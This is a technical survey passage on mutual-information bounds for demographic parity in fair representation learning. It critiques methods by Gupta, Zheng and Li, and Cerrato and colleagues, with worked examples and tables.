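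Earlier researchers had often justified the criterion by the data-processing inequality, I(D;S) ≤ I(T;S). Gupta and colleagues point out that this inequality alone implies nothing about the size of the gap. It limits how many bits of information the decision carries about S, but the same number of bits can go with very different approval rates. Suppose the two groups are equally large. A lender who approves 2% of group A and nobody in group B has a gap of 2 points, and a lender who approves 56% of group A and 44% of group B has a gap of 12 points, but both lenders' decisions carry about 0.01 bits about S.

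For the same reason, reducing the information does not always reduce the gap. If the first lender switches to approving 55% and 45%, the information falls from 0.010 to 0.007 bits while the gap rises from 2 points to 10. Gupta and colleagues had claimed in the conference version of their paper that reducing the information always reduces the gap. After a reader spotted an error in the theorem, they corrected the paper and now conclude only that limited information means a limited gap.

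The proof measures how far apart the two groups' distributions of T are:

V = Σ |p(t|A) − p(t|B)|,

where the sum runs over the values of T. V is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never overlap. The gap of any classifier is at most V. I(T;S) is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between a group's distribution of T and that of the whole population. A known inequality gives a minimum f(V) for the divergence between two distributions that are V apart, and f(V) is close to V²/2 when V is small. Putting these steps together gives, in nats,

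g(π, Δ) = (1−π) f(πΔ) + π f((1−π)Δ).

The first step is loose by a factor of two. The differences p(t|A) − p(t|B) sum to zero, so the positive ones sum to V/2. A classifier's gap is largest when it approves people exactly where the difference is positive, so the gap is at most V/2. The published formula is correct, but for small amounts of information its bound is about twice the largest gap any classifier can produce.

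### Two equally large groups

When the groups are equally large, there is a short derivation of the exact limit. Let A be the group with the higher approval rate, and treat the decision as a guess about the group: A for everyone approved, B for everyone refused. The guess is right with probability

½ P(D=1|S=A) + ½ P(D=0|S=B) = ½ + Δ/2.

For someone who knows the decision, learning the person's group is the same as learning whether the guess was right. The remaining uncertainty about S is therefore at most the uncertainty about whether the guess is right:

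H(S|D) ≤ h(½ + Δ/2).

This is Fano's inequality for two groups. Since H(S) is 1 bit, the data-processing inequality then gives

I(T;S) ≥ I(D;S) ≥ 1 − h(½ + Δ/2).

This limit cannot be improved, because a single neuron that fires with probability ½ + Δ/2 in one group and ½ − Δ/2 in the other carries exactly this much information about the group.

The table gives the largest possible gap in percentage points. The column for a 5% minority comes from a numerical search over all pairs of approval rates.

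| I(T;S) in bits | Two equal groups | 5% minority | Two equal groups, formula of Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 0.001 | 3.7 | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.01 | 11.8 | 26.8 | 23.5 |
| 0.1 | 36.8 | 78.0 | 74.2 |

With groups of equal size, mutual information of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 bits allows gaps of up to about 4, 12 and 37 percentage points. For small amounts of information, the largest gap is about 1.18 times the square root of the number of bits. The producer therefore has to remove 99% of the remaining information to make the largest gap ten times smaller. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points requires I(T;S) to be below 0.0018 bits.

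Researchers have used much higher limits in training. Song and colleagues, for example, set a limit of 0.1 nats, or 0.14 bits, for gender in the Adult dataset. About two thirds of the people in the data are men, so even if the true information met that limit, the worst classifier could have a gap of about 47 points. They measured a gap of 5.7 points with one of their layers. The conversion covers the worst classifier anyone could build, and researchers found in 2025 that such bounds are loose in practice.

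### Small minorities and many groups

A small minority can suffer a large gap at little cost in bits. If a minority makes up 5% of the population and the lender approves 67.4% of its members and 40.6% of everyone else, the decisions carry only 0.01 bits about S:

h(0.05 × 0.674 + 0.95 × 0.406) − 0.05 h(0.674) − 0.95 h(0.406) ≈ 0.01.

The gap is 27 percentage points, whereas it could be at most 12 for groups of equal size with the same mutual information. The gap can be larger here because mutual information is an average over people, and 95% of them belong to a group whose approval rate is close to the overall rate of 41.9%. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with a minority this small, the producer would need to keep I(T;S) below about 0.0003 bits.

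Zheng and Li (2022) noticed in *InfoCensor* that severe discrimination against a small group may barely affect mutual information. They therefore compute the information in a model's predictions as if every group were the same size. The decisions in the example then carry 0.053 bits, and the formula for two equal groups gives the correct largest gap, 27 points. Weighting the groups equally does not change the gap itself, because approval rates within a group do not depend on its size.

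For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues proved that

I(T;S) ≥ f(αΔ),

where Δ is the largest gap between any two groups and α is the share of the smallest group. This version is weak. If the smallest group makes up 1% of the population, it allows a gap of 100 points as soon as the layer carries more than 0.00007 bits. They note that α can instead be the smaller share of the two groups whose distributions of T differ most.

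Looking at one pair of groups at a time gives a better limit. I(T;S) is at least the pair's share of the population multiplied by the information T carries about group membership within the pair. With eight equally large groups and a layer with 0.01 bits, any pair makes up a quarter of the population, so the layer can carry up to 0.04 bits within the pair, and the gap between the two groups can reach 23 points. That is about twice the largest gap possible with two equally large groups and the same total information.

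### An attacker's chance of guessing the group

The number of bits also limits how well anyone can infer a person's group from the layer. Zheng and Li studied this as a privacy problem. In their setting, a user's device runs the first part of a network and sends the hidden layer to a company's server, which completes the prediction. The company might also train a model to infer the user's gender or race from the layer. For two equally large groups, they proved that this attacker's chance of being right is at most

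½ [1 + √(1 − (1 − I(T;S))²)],

with the information in bits. At 0.01 bits this is 57%, and at zero bits it is 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Fano's inequality gives a slightly lower limit on the attacker's accuracy. If the attacker is right with probability p, then I(T;S) ≥ 1 − h(p), so 0.01 bits allow an accuracy of at most 56%. If the groups are equal in size, the bound of McNamara and colleagues then limits the gap in decisions to 12 points.

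For an attribute with k equally common values, Zheng and Li limit an attacker's chance of guessing the value correctly to (I(T;S) + 1)/log₂ k. With two groups this is always at least 1, so the limit is useful only for attributes with many values, and even then it is loose. In one of their experiments, the attribute is which of 22 Twitter users wrote the text. If all 22 were equally common and the layer carried no information about them, the limit would be 22%, although the attacker's true chance would be under 5%.

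When the minority is small, an attacker's accuracy can fail to reveal a large gap in decisions. In the example with the 5% minority, the gap is 27 points, but only 8% of the approved people belong to the minority. An attacker who sees the decisions still does best by guessing "majority" for everyone, which is right 95% of the time, the same as without the decisions. Someone who judged the layer by this accuracy would find no leak.

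InfoCensor adds random noise to the layer during both training and use, and penalises both I(T;S) and I(D;S). To estimate I(T;S), Zheng and Li treat each group's distribution of T as a mixture of the normal distributions of its members in a training batch. They tested the method on more than 23,000 photographs of faces, using it to predict age, with gender as S. The better of two attacks identified gender 83% of the time after ordinary training, 79% after adversarial training and 61% with InfoCensor. Accuracy on age stayed at about 54%.

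The average gap in the age predictions fell only from 0.045 to 0.042. With the penalty on I(T;S) alone, the attack succeeded 63% of the time and the average gap was 0.048, slightly larger than after ordinary training. With the penalty on I(D;S) alone, the gap was 0.041, but the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. Hiding the group better in the layer therefore did not necessarily make this classifier fairer. An attack success rate of 61% was also not close to invariance. With two equally large groups, a user who approved only the people the attacker classified as men would create a gap of about 23 points between the groups' approval rates.

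### Training with a contrastive bound

Gupta and colleagues also proposed a training method. It maximises

I(T;Y|S) − β I(T;S),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is the information about the outcome among people of the same group. Conditioning on S has the same purpose here as in the objective of Song and colleagues. One drawback appears when the features predict the outcome only in combination with S. The objective then favours information that a user without access to S cannot use.

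For the penalty they used the decomposition of Moyer and colleagues, I(T;S) = I(T;X) − I(T;X|S). They bounded I(T;X) from above with the divergence term of the Variational Fair Autoencoder. For I(T;X|S), they replaced Moyer and colleagues' decoder with a matching task. A scoring function f receives one person's features x and group s, together with the layers t₁ to t_M of M people from that group, including the person's own layer t. The bound is

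I(T;X|S) ≥ average of ln [ e^f(t,x,s) / ( (1/M) Σⱼ e^f(tⱼ,x,s) ) ].

It is high when f scores the person's own layer much higher than the others. S usually has only a few values, so it is easy to find other people from the same group in a training batch.

This estimate does not require a model of how the features are distributed. It also avoids the unknown constant H(X|S) in the decoder bound, so the two bounds together give a numerical upper limit on I(T;S). The estimate from the matching task can never exceed ln M nats, because the denominator includes the person's own score. A small M may make the upper limit far too high, but it does not make it too low.

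In their main experiments, however, Gupta and colleagues doubled the weight on I(T;X|S) because this gave better results. The quantity they minimised, I(T;X) − 2 I(T;X|S), is no longer an upper bound on I(T;S), so a low score does not guarantee a small gap in decisions. In the earlier example of a file with two coins, the first of which is S, a layer that copies both coins scores 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, although it reveals S completely. A layer that copies only the second coin scores 1 − 2 = −1, so minimising the score still favours this layer.

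### Results on Adult and Heritage Health

Gupta and colleagues tested the method on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and on Heritage Health, with nine age bands. Every method produced a layer of eight numbers at many settings. For each layer they trained a small neural network five times and recorded its average accuracy and largest gap.

They summarised each method by the area over its parity–accuracy curve, which is large if the method predicts accurately under many different limits on the gap. The area counts only accuracy above that of always guessing the larger class, and excludes layers whose gap exceeds the gap in the true outcomes. A score of 1 would require a classifier whose predictions match the true outcomes except for the fewest changes needed to meet each limit.

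The comparison included two adversarial methods whose papers had reported almost perfect invariance on Adult. Roy and Boddeti's MaxEnt-ARL trains the encoder to make the adversary as uncertain as possible about S, and Adversarial Forgetting, by Jaiswal and colleagues, learns to mask parts of the representation.

| Method | Adult | Heritage Health |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive bound (Gupta and colleagues) | 0.307 | 0.319 |
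| Song and colleagues | 0.251 | 0.202 |
| Moyer and colleagues | 0.182 | 0.191 |
| *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* | 0.155 | two groups only |
| MaxEnt-ARL | 0.144 | 0 |
| Adversarial Forgetting | 0.087 | 0.156 |

On Adult, Song and colleagues' method was competitive when the permitted gap was small. It fell behind at larger gaps, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to its loose upper bound, C₁.

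The type of classifier mattered much less for the contrastive method than for some of the adversarial ones. The contrastive method scored 0.309 on Adult with logistic regression and 0.303 with a random forest. The score for the method of *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* fell from 0.235 with logistic regression to 0.089 with a random forest, as would be expected if its encoder hid information only from simple models. Still, good results with all five kinds of classifier that Gupta and colleagues tried do not establish how large a gap another classifier might have.

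In separate tests on Adult, rewarding I(T;Y|S) instead of I(T;Y) reduced the gap with a smaller loss of accuracy, and the matching task reached lower gaps than a decoder. A producer can explore the trade-off with less training by changing β in small steps and continuing to train the same model. Covering thirty settings this way took 780 passes through the data, compared with 6,000 when training every model from scratch.

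### When no information means no bias

Cerrato and colleagues state that zero mutual information between T and S gives unbiased decisions. This holds under six conditions. The decision must use only T, apply the same rule to everyone, and be made about the population in which T is independent of S. "Bias" must mean a demographic parity gap, S must cover combinations of sensitive attributes, and the true mutual information, not only its estimate, must be zero.

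If the user adds another feature W, the combined information is

I(T,W;S) = I(T;S) + I(W;S|T).

The second term can be large even if T and W are each independent of S. For example, if T and W are the two coins from the opening section, a lender who approves people whose coins differ approves everyone in one group and no one in the other.

Using different cut-offs for different people can make approval rates differ by group, even if the lender never asks which group an applicant belongs to. Suppose T is a score spread evenly between 0 and 1 for each group at each of a bank's two branches. One branch approves scores above 0.5 and the other approves scores above 0.7. If 80% of group A but only 20% of group B use the first branch, the bank approves 46% of group A and 34% of group B.

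A change of population can also break the guarantee. Suppose T records whether a person rents their home, and 40% of each group rent in the town where the producer trained the encoder. In another town, 30% of group A and 60% of group B rent. A lender who refuses renters has no gap between the groups in the first town and a gap of 30 points in the second. A change in the sizes of the groups alone leaves a perfectly invariant layer invariant, but it changes the number of bits any other layer carries about the group, as in the example with the 5% minority.

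Equal approval rates may also not be what people mean by fairness. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer can satisfy demographic parity by hiring qualified candidates from one group and random candidates from the other. Gupta and colleagues reply that limited mutual information prevents this, because nobody can tell from T which group a person belongs to. That does stop the user of T from deliberately treating the groups differently, but the encoder may already have treated them differently when it produced T.

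Suppose half of each group is qualified, and the available features identify qualified people perfectly in group A but are useless in group B. An encoder could output T = 1 for the qualified half of group A and for a random half of group B. T is then independent of S, so I(T;S) = 0. An employer who hires everyone with T = 1 hires all the qualified candidates in group A but only half of those in group B. This can happen without bad faith, for instance if one group has much thinner credit files. If base rates differ between groups, even decisions that match every true outcome violate demographic parity.

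### Groups defined by several attributes

A layer can be independent of gender and of race but still carry information about their combination. *INFOFAIR* (Kang, Xie and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with job offers to men and women of two imaginary races, orange and green. Men and women receive offers at the same rate, and so do orange and green applicants, but orange men and green women receive them more often than green men and orange women. In the most extreme case, with four equally large groups, every orange man and green woman receives an offer and nobody else does. The offer rate is then 50% for each gender and each race, but the gap between the combined groups is 100 percentage points. This example has the same structure as the earlier one with two coins, with gender and race as the coins.

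Kang and colleagues therefore define S as the list of all sensitive attributes together. If the decision is independent of this list, it is independent of every attribute and every combination of them. Independence from each attribute separately does not guarantee independence from the list. Zheng and Li's version for several attributes averages one penalty per attribute, so it would not detect the extreme case above.

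To estimate the information, Kang and colleagues train a predictor of S and add a correction for its errors. An exact correction would give the true mutual information instead of a lower bound. But their correction is a weighted sum of the network's output and the sensitive attributes, with no term that combines the two, so it cannot compensate when the predictor misses an association between a particular output and a particular group.

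The improvement was modest for groups defined by two attributes. The table shows the average gap between these groups before and after training with the method. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions.

| Dataset | Attributes | Gap before | Gap after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | gender and race | 0.234 | 0.231 | 0.972 | 0.877 |
| Adult | gender and race | 0.083 | 0.082 | 0.830 | 0.818 |
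| Dutch Census | gender and marital status | 0.172 | 0.128 | 0.832 | 0.819 |

Two other methods removed the gap entirely on all three datasets, but only by giving everyone the same prediction.

Monnier and colleagues obtained larger reductions by penalising the information in a model's predictions directly. On Adult, they combined sex, race and family relationship into eight groups. With a strong enough penalty, the gap between every pair of groups was below 20 points. They warn that each training batch must contain enough people from every group. Their results were weaker when they compared only people with high incomes, because few non-white people in the data have high incomes and the estimated probabilities for them are unreliable.

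They also compared their penalty with one that directly reduces differences in approval rates, using 20 combinations of sex and race as the groups. With both penalties set high, their model's predictions had less mutual information with the group (0.0045 against 0.0054), but the differences between each group's approval rate and the overall rate added up to more (0.191 against 0.081). The other model's smaller differences came with lower accuracy (0.602 against 0.788).

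### Information that appeared only after rescaling

A low estimate of I(T;S) does not rule out a large gap in decisions if the true value is high. Gupta and colleagues found this problem in MaxEnt-ARL and Adversarial Forgetting, which had been reported as invariant on Adult because classifiers failed to predict gender from the layer. In the new tests, some of their layers led to larger gaps than a network trained without regard to fairness.

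To find out why, Gupta and colleagues trained a classifier of the same design as the original adversary to predict gender. On the unmodified layers, it did no better than always guessing the larger group. They then applied standard scaling, a routine step that subtracts each neuron's average and divides by the neuron's standard deviation. After scaling, the same kind of classifier predicted gender easily.

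Standard scaling is reversible, so it cannot change I(T;S). The information must have been in the layer all along, in a form the classifier failed to learn. This can happen with the neuron from the binning example, which outputs 0.501 for group A and 0.502 for group B. If the two groups are equally large, scaling turns these values into −1 and +1, and a difference that a network could hardly learn from in training becomes the largest in the data.

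Gupta and colleagues also tried to fix MaxEnt-ARL by adding batch normalisation to the adversary, which rescales its inputs during training in much the same way. This made little difference, and a new classifier could still recover gender after scaling. They concluded that adversarial training may obscure information about the group without removing it.

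## 2022 to 2023: computing the information with random binary neurons

Calculating I(T;S) exactly would make adversaries and bounds unnecessary, but nobody can do this for a layer of continuous numbers whose distribution is unknown. In a method presented at AAAI in 2023, Cerrato and colleagues therefore made the neurons of one layer output random zeros and ones, because the information in each such neuron has a simple formula. The randomness also lets training remove information about S, which it often cannot do in a deterministic network.

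### From an activation to a number of bits

Each neuron in the random layer starts with an ordinary calculation. It takes the activations t₁ to tₙ of the layer before it, multiplies them by learned weights, averages the results and applies the sigmoid function:

θᵢ(x) = σ( (1/n) Σⱼ wⱼ tⱼ ).

The result is between 0 and 1, and the neuron fires (Tᵢ = 1) with that probability. Later layers receive only the zeros and ones. Each neuron is sampled separately, so for a given person, one neuron's output does not help predict another's.

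To measure a neuron's information about S, one averages its probabilities within each group and over everyone. Call these averages pᵢ(s) and pᵢ. Then

I(Tᵢ;S) = h(pᵢ) − Σₛ p(s) h(pᵢ(s)).

Suppose a batch contains two people from group A, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3, and two from group B, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6. The group averages are 0.6 and 0.4, so this neuron carries the same 0.029 bits as the one in the opening section.

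θᵢ has to be averaged over the group before the entropy is computed. Cerrato and colleagues write the entropy formula with θᵢ itself, which gives the uncertainty of the draw for one person. If θᵢ is 0.1 for half of a group and 0.9 for the other half, the average is 0.5 and the neuron's entropy within the group is 1 bit. Averaging the individual entropies would give only 0.47 bits, which is the uncertainty that remains when each person's features are already known.

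Training minimises

γ Σᵢ I(Tᵢ;S) + (1−γ) × (loss for predicting Y),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The averages pᵢ(s) change smoothly with the weights, so the penalty does not have the flat stretches that make exact mutual information useless for training a deterministic network. The prediction loss is more awkward because it depends on draws that jump between 0 and 1. Researchers who train binary neurons usually substitute an artificial gradient. Nothnagel and Geiger, whose binary neurons are deterministic, pass the gradient through the rounding step unchanged if the neuron's input is between −1 and 1, and otherwise set it to zero.

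Only one layer has to be random. Cerrato and colleagues tried networks made entirely of random binary layers, as well as hybrids in which only the last layer before the output was random and the rest were ordinary. The hybrids did best in every case.

This method is called BinaryBernoulli. A second version, BinaryMI, treats the whole layer as a single variable. For a layer of two neurons, it counts how many people produce each of the patterns 00, 01, 10 and 11, first in the whole sample and then in each group. It then puts the observed frequencies into the formula for I(T;S), which gives a plug-in estimate. BinaryMI can therefore detect information that neurons carry only in combination, as in the example of the two coins. BinaryBernoulli ignores this information, which the paper justifies with a lemma.

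### The lemma and its missing step

The lemma states that the separate amounts of information add up to at least the joint amount:

Σᵢ I(Tᵢ;S) ≥ I(T;S).

If this were always true, a sum of zero would prove that the layer is group-invariant, without any adversary. The proof uses total correlation, a measure of how strongly the neurons depend on each other:

TC(T) = Σᵢ H(Tᵢ) − H(T).

It is zero if the neurons are independent and positive otherwise. TC(T|S) is the same quantity computed within each group and averaged over the groups. Subtracting one from the other gives

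TC(T) − TC(T|S) = Σᵢ I(Tᵢ;S) − I(T;S).

The proof is correct up to this point, but its next claim, that the left side is never negative, has no supporting argument. Neither of the two terms on that side can be negative, but the second can be larger than the first, so their difference can be negative. *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation* (Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2018) introduced this difference to measure how well one variable explains the dependence among others, and it invokes non-negativity only for total correlation itself.

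Earlier work on synergy had already shown this. Griffith and Koch reviewed an older measure of synergy, which is the same difference with the opposite sign, and described it as positive for synergy and negative for redundancy. For two neurons, the difference is a form of interaction information. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, explained that interaction information can be negative because it mixes redundancy with synergy.

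The lemma therefore holds for two neurons when their redundancy is at least as large as their synergy. In a wide layer, redundancy may well push the sum above I(T;S) at the start of training. But the penalty removes this redundancy as it pushes each I(Tᵢ;S) toward zero. Once every I(Tᵢ;S) is zero, any information about S left in the layer must be synergy.

### A layer with no penalty and 0.32 bits

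A layer of two random neurons is enough to show the failure. Let the features a and b be the two fair coins from the opening section, with S = 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first neuron copies a with a 10% chance of error, and the second copies b in the same way. A sigmoid neuron can do this with an input of about 2.2 for a probability of 0.9 and −2.2 for a probability of 0.1.

If a and b differ, the neurons differ when both copies are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If a and b match, the neurons differ only when exactly one copy is wrong, which has probability 0.18. The table gives the distribution of patterns in each group.

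| T₁ | T₂ | Probability if S = 0 | Probability if S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Each neuron fires half the time in both groups, so I(T₁;S) = I(T₂;S) = 0 and the penalty is zero. The joint information is

I(T;S) = 1 − h(0.18) ≈ 0.32 bits.

A lender who approves people whose neurons differ approves 18% of one group and 82% of the other.

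The prediction loss can push a network towards such a layer. Suppose the true outcome Y equals S for 90% of people and is otherwise unrelated to a and b. A network that predicts a positive outcome whenever the two neurons differ is right 76% of the time, compared with 50% for a network with no information about S. This improvement does not increase the penalty, so raising γ does not prevent it as long as γ stays below 1. If the copying errors then fall to zero, accuracy rises to 90% and I(T;S) rises to the full 1 bit, while the penalty remains zero.

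### When the sum is an upper bound

Rearranging the identity in the proof shows what the lemma needs:

I(T;S) = Σᵢ I(Tᵢ;S) + TC(T|S) − TC(T).

The sum is an upper bound whenever the neurons depend on each other no more strongly within groups than in the whole population. The simplest case is a layer whose neurons are independent within each group, which makes TC(T|S) zero. This would happen if every neuron fired with a probability that depended only on the person's group.

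Random draws do not guarantee this independence, because they make the neurons independent only for people with the same features X. People in the same group have different features, and these can make the neurons vary together. In the counterexample, a and b are always opposite in the group S = 1, so the two neurons usually differ there even though they are drawn separately.

If the neurons are independent in the population as a whole, as they are in the counterexample, the inequality reverses, and the sum is at most I(T;S). This follows from a lemma that Steudel and Ay (2010) proved in *Information-theoretic inference of common ancestors* to infer hidden common causes from data. Researchers often try to make the neurons of a layer independent so that the layer is easier to interpret. Combined with BinaryBernoulli, this would turn the penalty into a lower bound, which has the same weakness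 as an adversary's score.

Separate draws do guarantee a similar inequality with the features in place of the sensitive attribute:

Σᵢ I(Tᵢ;X) ≥ I(T;X) ≥ I(T;S).

The first step holds because the draws are independent given X, and the second is the data-processing inequality. In the counterexample, each neuron carries 1 − h(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about the features, so the bound is 1.06 bits, while the true value is 0.32 bits. Like the original penalty, this bound can be computed neuron by neuron, but it limits everything the layer can hold about a person, much as C₁ does in the method of Song and colleagues. Adding TC(T|S) to the original sum would also give a valid bound, but computing that term requires the joint distribution of all the neurons, which BinaryBernoulli was meant to avoid.

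A penalty of zero still guarantees that the layer's average activations are the same in every group, because I(Tᵢ;S) = 0 for every neuron and the distribution of a binary neuron depends only on how often it fires. This is the condition for linear erasure in *LEACE*, which prevents linear predictors from recovering S, but not more flexible ones. For binary neurons, BinaryBernoulli therefore aims at linear erasure, but by training the encoder instead of editing a finished layer.

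### Counting patterns with too few people

BinaryMI does not depend on the lemma, but it requires data on enough people to fill the table of patterns. A layer of m binary neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns, and Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that the required number of samples grows exponentially with m.

Nothnagel and Geiger tested when this becomes a problem. They drew 1,000 samples from up to 20 independent binary neurons and compared the plug-in estimate of the entropy with the true value, which is easy to calculate for such neurons. The estimate became too low at about seven or eight neurons. With more neurons it levelled off at log₂ 1000 ≈ 10 bits, because almost every sample had a unique pattern. They consider the estimate reliable for up to seven neurons with about 800 samples and up to ten with 10,000, based on this experiment and on theoretical results.

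Their experiment concerns entropy, which the plug-in estimator underestimates on average. But the estimator overestimates I(T;S) = H(T) − H(T|S) on average, because it underestimates H(T|S) by more than H(T). The error in H(T|S) is larger because each group has fewer people than the full sample to spread over the same patterns.

Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the size of this error for large samples. For two variables with r and s possible values and n people, it is approximately

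(r−1)(s−1) / 2n nats.

With m binary neurons and two groups, this becomes (2ᵐ−1)/2n. The table compares the formula with the average estimate for 1,000 people split equally between two groups, when every neuron is a fair coin and the true information is zero. The last column follows from the probability that people share a pattern.

| Neurons | Possible patterns | Error by the formula, in bits | Average estimate, in bits |
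|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 23.6 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 756 | 1.00 |

With seven neurons, a perfectly invariant layer appears to carry 0.1 bits of information about the group, which would allow a gap of up to 37 percentage points between two groups of equal size. With 20 neurons, it appears to reveal everyone's group, because the estimated entropy is about log₂ 1000 bits for the whole sample and log₂ 500 bits within each group. The difference is 1 bit whatever the layer has learned. Continuous activations have the same problem in a finite sample.

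*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes the same effect in ordinary ReLU networks, where a pattern records which neurons are active. Once almost every pattern belongs to a single sample, the estimated information between pattern and label approaches the entropy of the label. The paper compares four standard bias corrections and concludes that they do not fix such estimates. The table suggests why the simplest correction fails. With 15 neurons, subtracting the formula's 23.6 bits from an estimate of 0.98 bits gives a negative number, but mutual information cannot be negative.

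The paper recommends reporting two warning signs with any estimate: the ratio of distinct patterns to samples and the share of patterns that occur only once. It also proposes merging patterns for which the network computes nearly the same linear function. Merging makes the counts more reliable, but merged patterns can carry less information than the originals, so a low estimate after merging would not prove that a layer is invariant.

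Cerrato and colleagues used small batches and, on two datasets, wide layers. The table lists the settings that their search selected for each method.

| Dataset | Method | Neurons per layer | People per batch | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | BinaryMI | 10 | 242 | 0.16 |
| COMPAS | BinaryBernoulli | 20 | 175 | 0.23 |
| Adult | BinaryMI | 50 | 228 | 0.01 |
| Adult | BinaryBernoulli | 50 | 225 | 0.04 |
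| Bank marketing | BinaryMI | 40 | 153 | 0.03 |
| Bank marketing | BinaryBernoulli | 30 | 240 | 0.60 |

Even the narrowest BinaryMI layer has too many neurons for an accurate estimate from one batch. If ten neurons behave like fair coins and the batch has 242 people in two equal groups, the estimate averages 0.89 bits when the true value is zero. Trained neurons are usually more predictable than coins, so a trained layer may use far fewer of its possible patterns, which would make the error smaller. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that nobody knows in advance how much smaller. Layers of 40 or 50 neurons have more than a trillion possible patterns, so the estimate is meaningful only if the layer uses a small number of them.

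As long as nearly everyone in a batch has a different pattern, the estimate stays close to the entropy of S. It can fall only if more people share patterns, so the penalty pushes the network to use fewer patterns, whatever they encode. BinaryMI may therefore work partly through general compression, like the binary strings of Gitiaux and Rangwala.

Small batches affect BinaryBernoulli much less because it never counts patterns. Chance differences between groups add at most about 1/(2n) nats per neuron by Bâ's formula, or about 0.16 bits in total for the 50 neurons and 225 people used on Adult. The total is usually smaller because averaging probabilities is more precise than averaging draws.

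### Repeated draws

Cerrato and colleagues suggest passing each person through the network several times to improve BinaryMI's estimate, but did not test this. Repeated passes remove the error that comes from drawing each neuron's output at random. If ten neurons fire with probability 0.5 for everyone, the correct value is zero, but a single pass for each of 242 people gives an estimate of about 0.89 bits. After many passes per person, every pattern is about equally common in both groups and the estimate approaches zero.

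Repeating the random draws for each person does not make up for having too few people. If the neurons' probabilities are close to 0 or 1, each person produces the same pattern almost every time. If these patterns are all different, the estimate stays at the entropy of S regardless of the number of draws.

The draws are not strictly necessary for the estimate, since the network already knows the probabilities. The chance that a person with features x produces the pattern t is

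P(T=t|X=x) = Πᵢ θᵢ(x)^tᵢ (1−θᵢ(x))^(1−tᵢ),

and averaging this over the members of a group gives the group's distribution of patterns. For ten neurons, a computer can easily do this for all 1,024 patterns. The result also varies smoothly with the weights, whereas counts change in jumps and have no gradient of their own.

A user who can draw the representation repeatedly for the same person can get around the guarantee. Suppose a single neuron fires with the probabilities from the earlier example with two prototypes, which are 0.5 for everyone in group A and either 0.1 or 0.9, equally often, in group B. One draw carries no information about S, but two draws for the same person agree 50% of the time in group A and 82% of the time in group B, so together they carry about 0.08 bits. With ten draws, the neuron fires between three and seven times for 89% of group A and 7% of group B.

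Averaging more draws gives the user a closer estimate of the underlying probability. With 100 draws the typical error is at most 0.05, so the zeros and ones reveal nearly as much as the continuous numbers they replaced. I(T;S) for a single draw then no longer limits what the user can learn.

This could happen even if nobody intends to identify groups. A bank might request a new representation each time a customer applies for a loan, or average its predictions over several draws to make them less erratic. To keep the guarantee, the producer has to store each person's first draw, return it every time and never release the probabilities. Even then, two applicants with identical files can receive different representations, and therefore different decisions.

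### Results on three fairness datasets

Cerrato and colleagues compared both methods with Xie's adversary and the Variational Fair Autoencoder on three datasets. In COMPAS, the task is to predict whether a defendant committed another crime within two years, and the sensitive attribute is ethnicity. In Adult, the task is to predict income, and the sensitive attribute is gender. In Bank marketing, the task is to predict who will open a term deposit, and the sensitive attribute is whether the person is under 25 or over 65.

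They measured accuracy by AUC and fairness in two ways. The first averages the demographic parity gap over 100 cut-offs. The second, group-dependent pairwise accuracy (GPA), measures how much the classifier's accuracy on positive cases from one group and negative cases from the other changes when the groups swap roles, so a lower GPA is better despite the name. GPA is closer to separation than to demographic parity, so even a perfectly invariant layer would not guarantee a low GPA.

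For each method, the researchers ran an automated search of up to 200 trials to find the settings with the best sum of AUC and the two fairness scores. They then evaluated these settings on data held out from the search. They ranked models by the same principle, counting a one-point loss in AUC the same as a one-point loss in fairness.

On COMPAS and Adult, BinaryMI had the best combination of accuracy and fairness, with BinaryBernoulli close behind. The two methods made very different trade-offs on Bank marketing, where BinaryBernoulli was almost perfectly fair and BinaryMI was very accurate. The ranking of the methods might change for a user who gives more weight to either fairness or accuracy.

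These results do not show that the mutual information penalty caused the improvement. On Adult, BinaryMI's γ was 0.01, and its estimate cannot exceed the entropy of gender, about 0.91 bits, so the penalty contributed less than 0.01 to the loss. The random binary layer may remove information about S even without the penalty. Training the same network with γ = 0 would separate the two effects.

The researchers also trained a random forest of 1,000 trees to predict S from the random layer. BinaryMI offered the best compromise between hiding S and preserving information about Y. BinaryBernoulli did well on Adult and Bank marketing, but its layer was comparatively far from invariant on COMPAS. Synergy would explain this, because a random forest can use combinations of neurons that the penalty doesn't account for, but a penalty too weak to equalise even the individual neurons would explain it equally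 well. The test was also limited because it used only one type of classifier. Cerrato and colleagues examined BinaryMI again in their 2024 review.

### How well γ controls the trade-off

A producer who wants a fairer model should be able to get one by raising γ. To check this, Cerrato and colleagues trained models on COMPAS at many values of γ and calculated the linear correlation between γ and fairness (measured as 1 − GPA), and between γ and AUC.

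| Method | Correlation of γ with fairness | Correlation of γ with AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BinaryBernoulli | 0.924 | −0.836 |
| BinaryMI | 0.781 | −0.760 |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | −0.168 | 0.173 |

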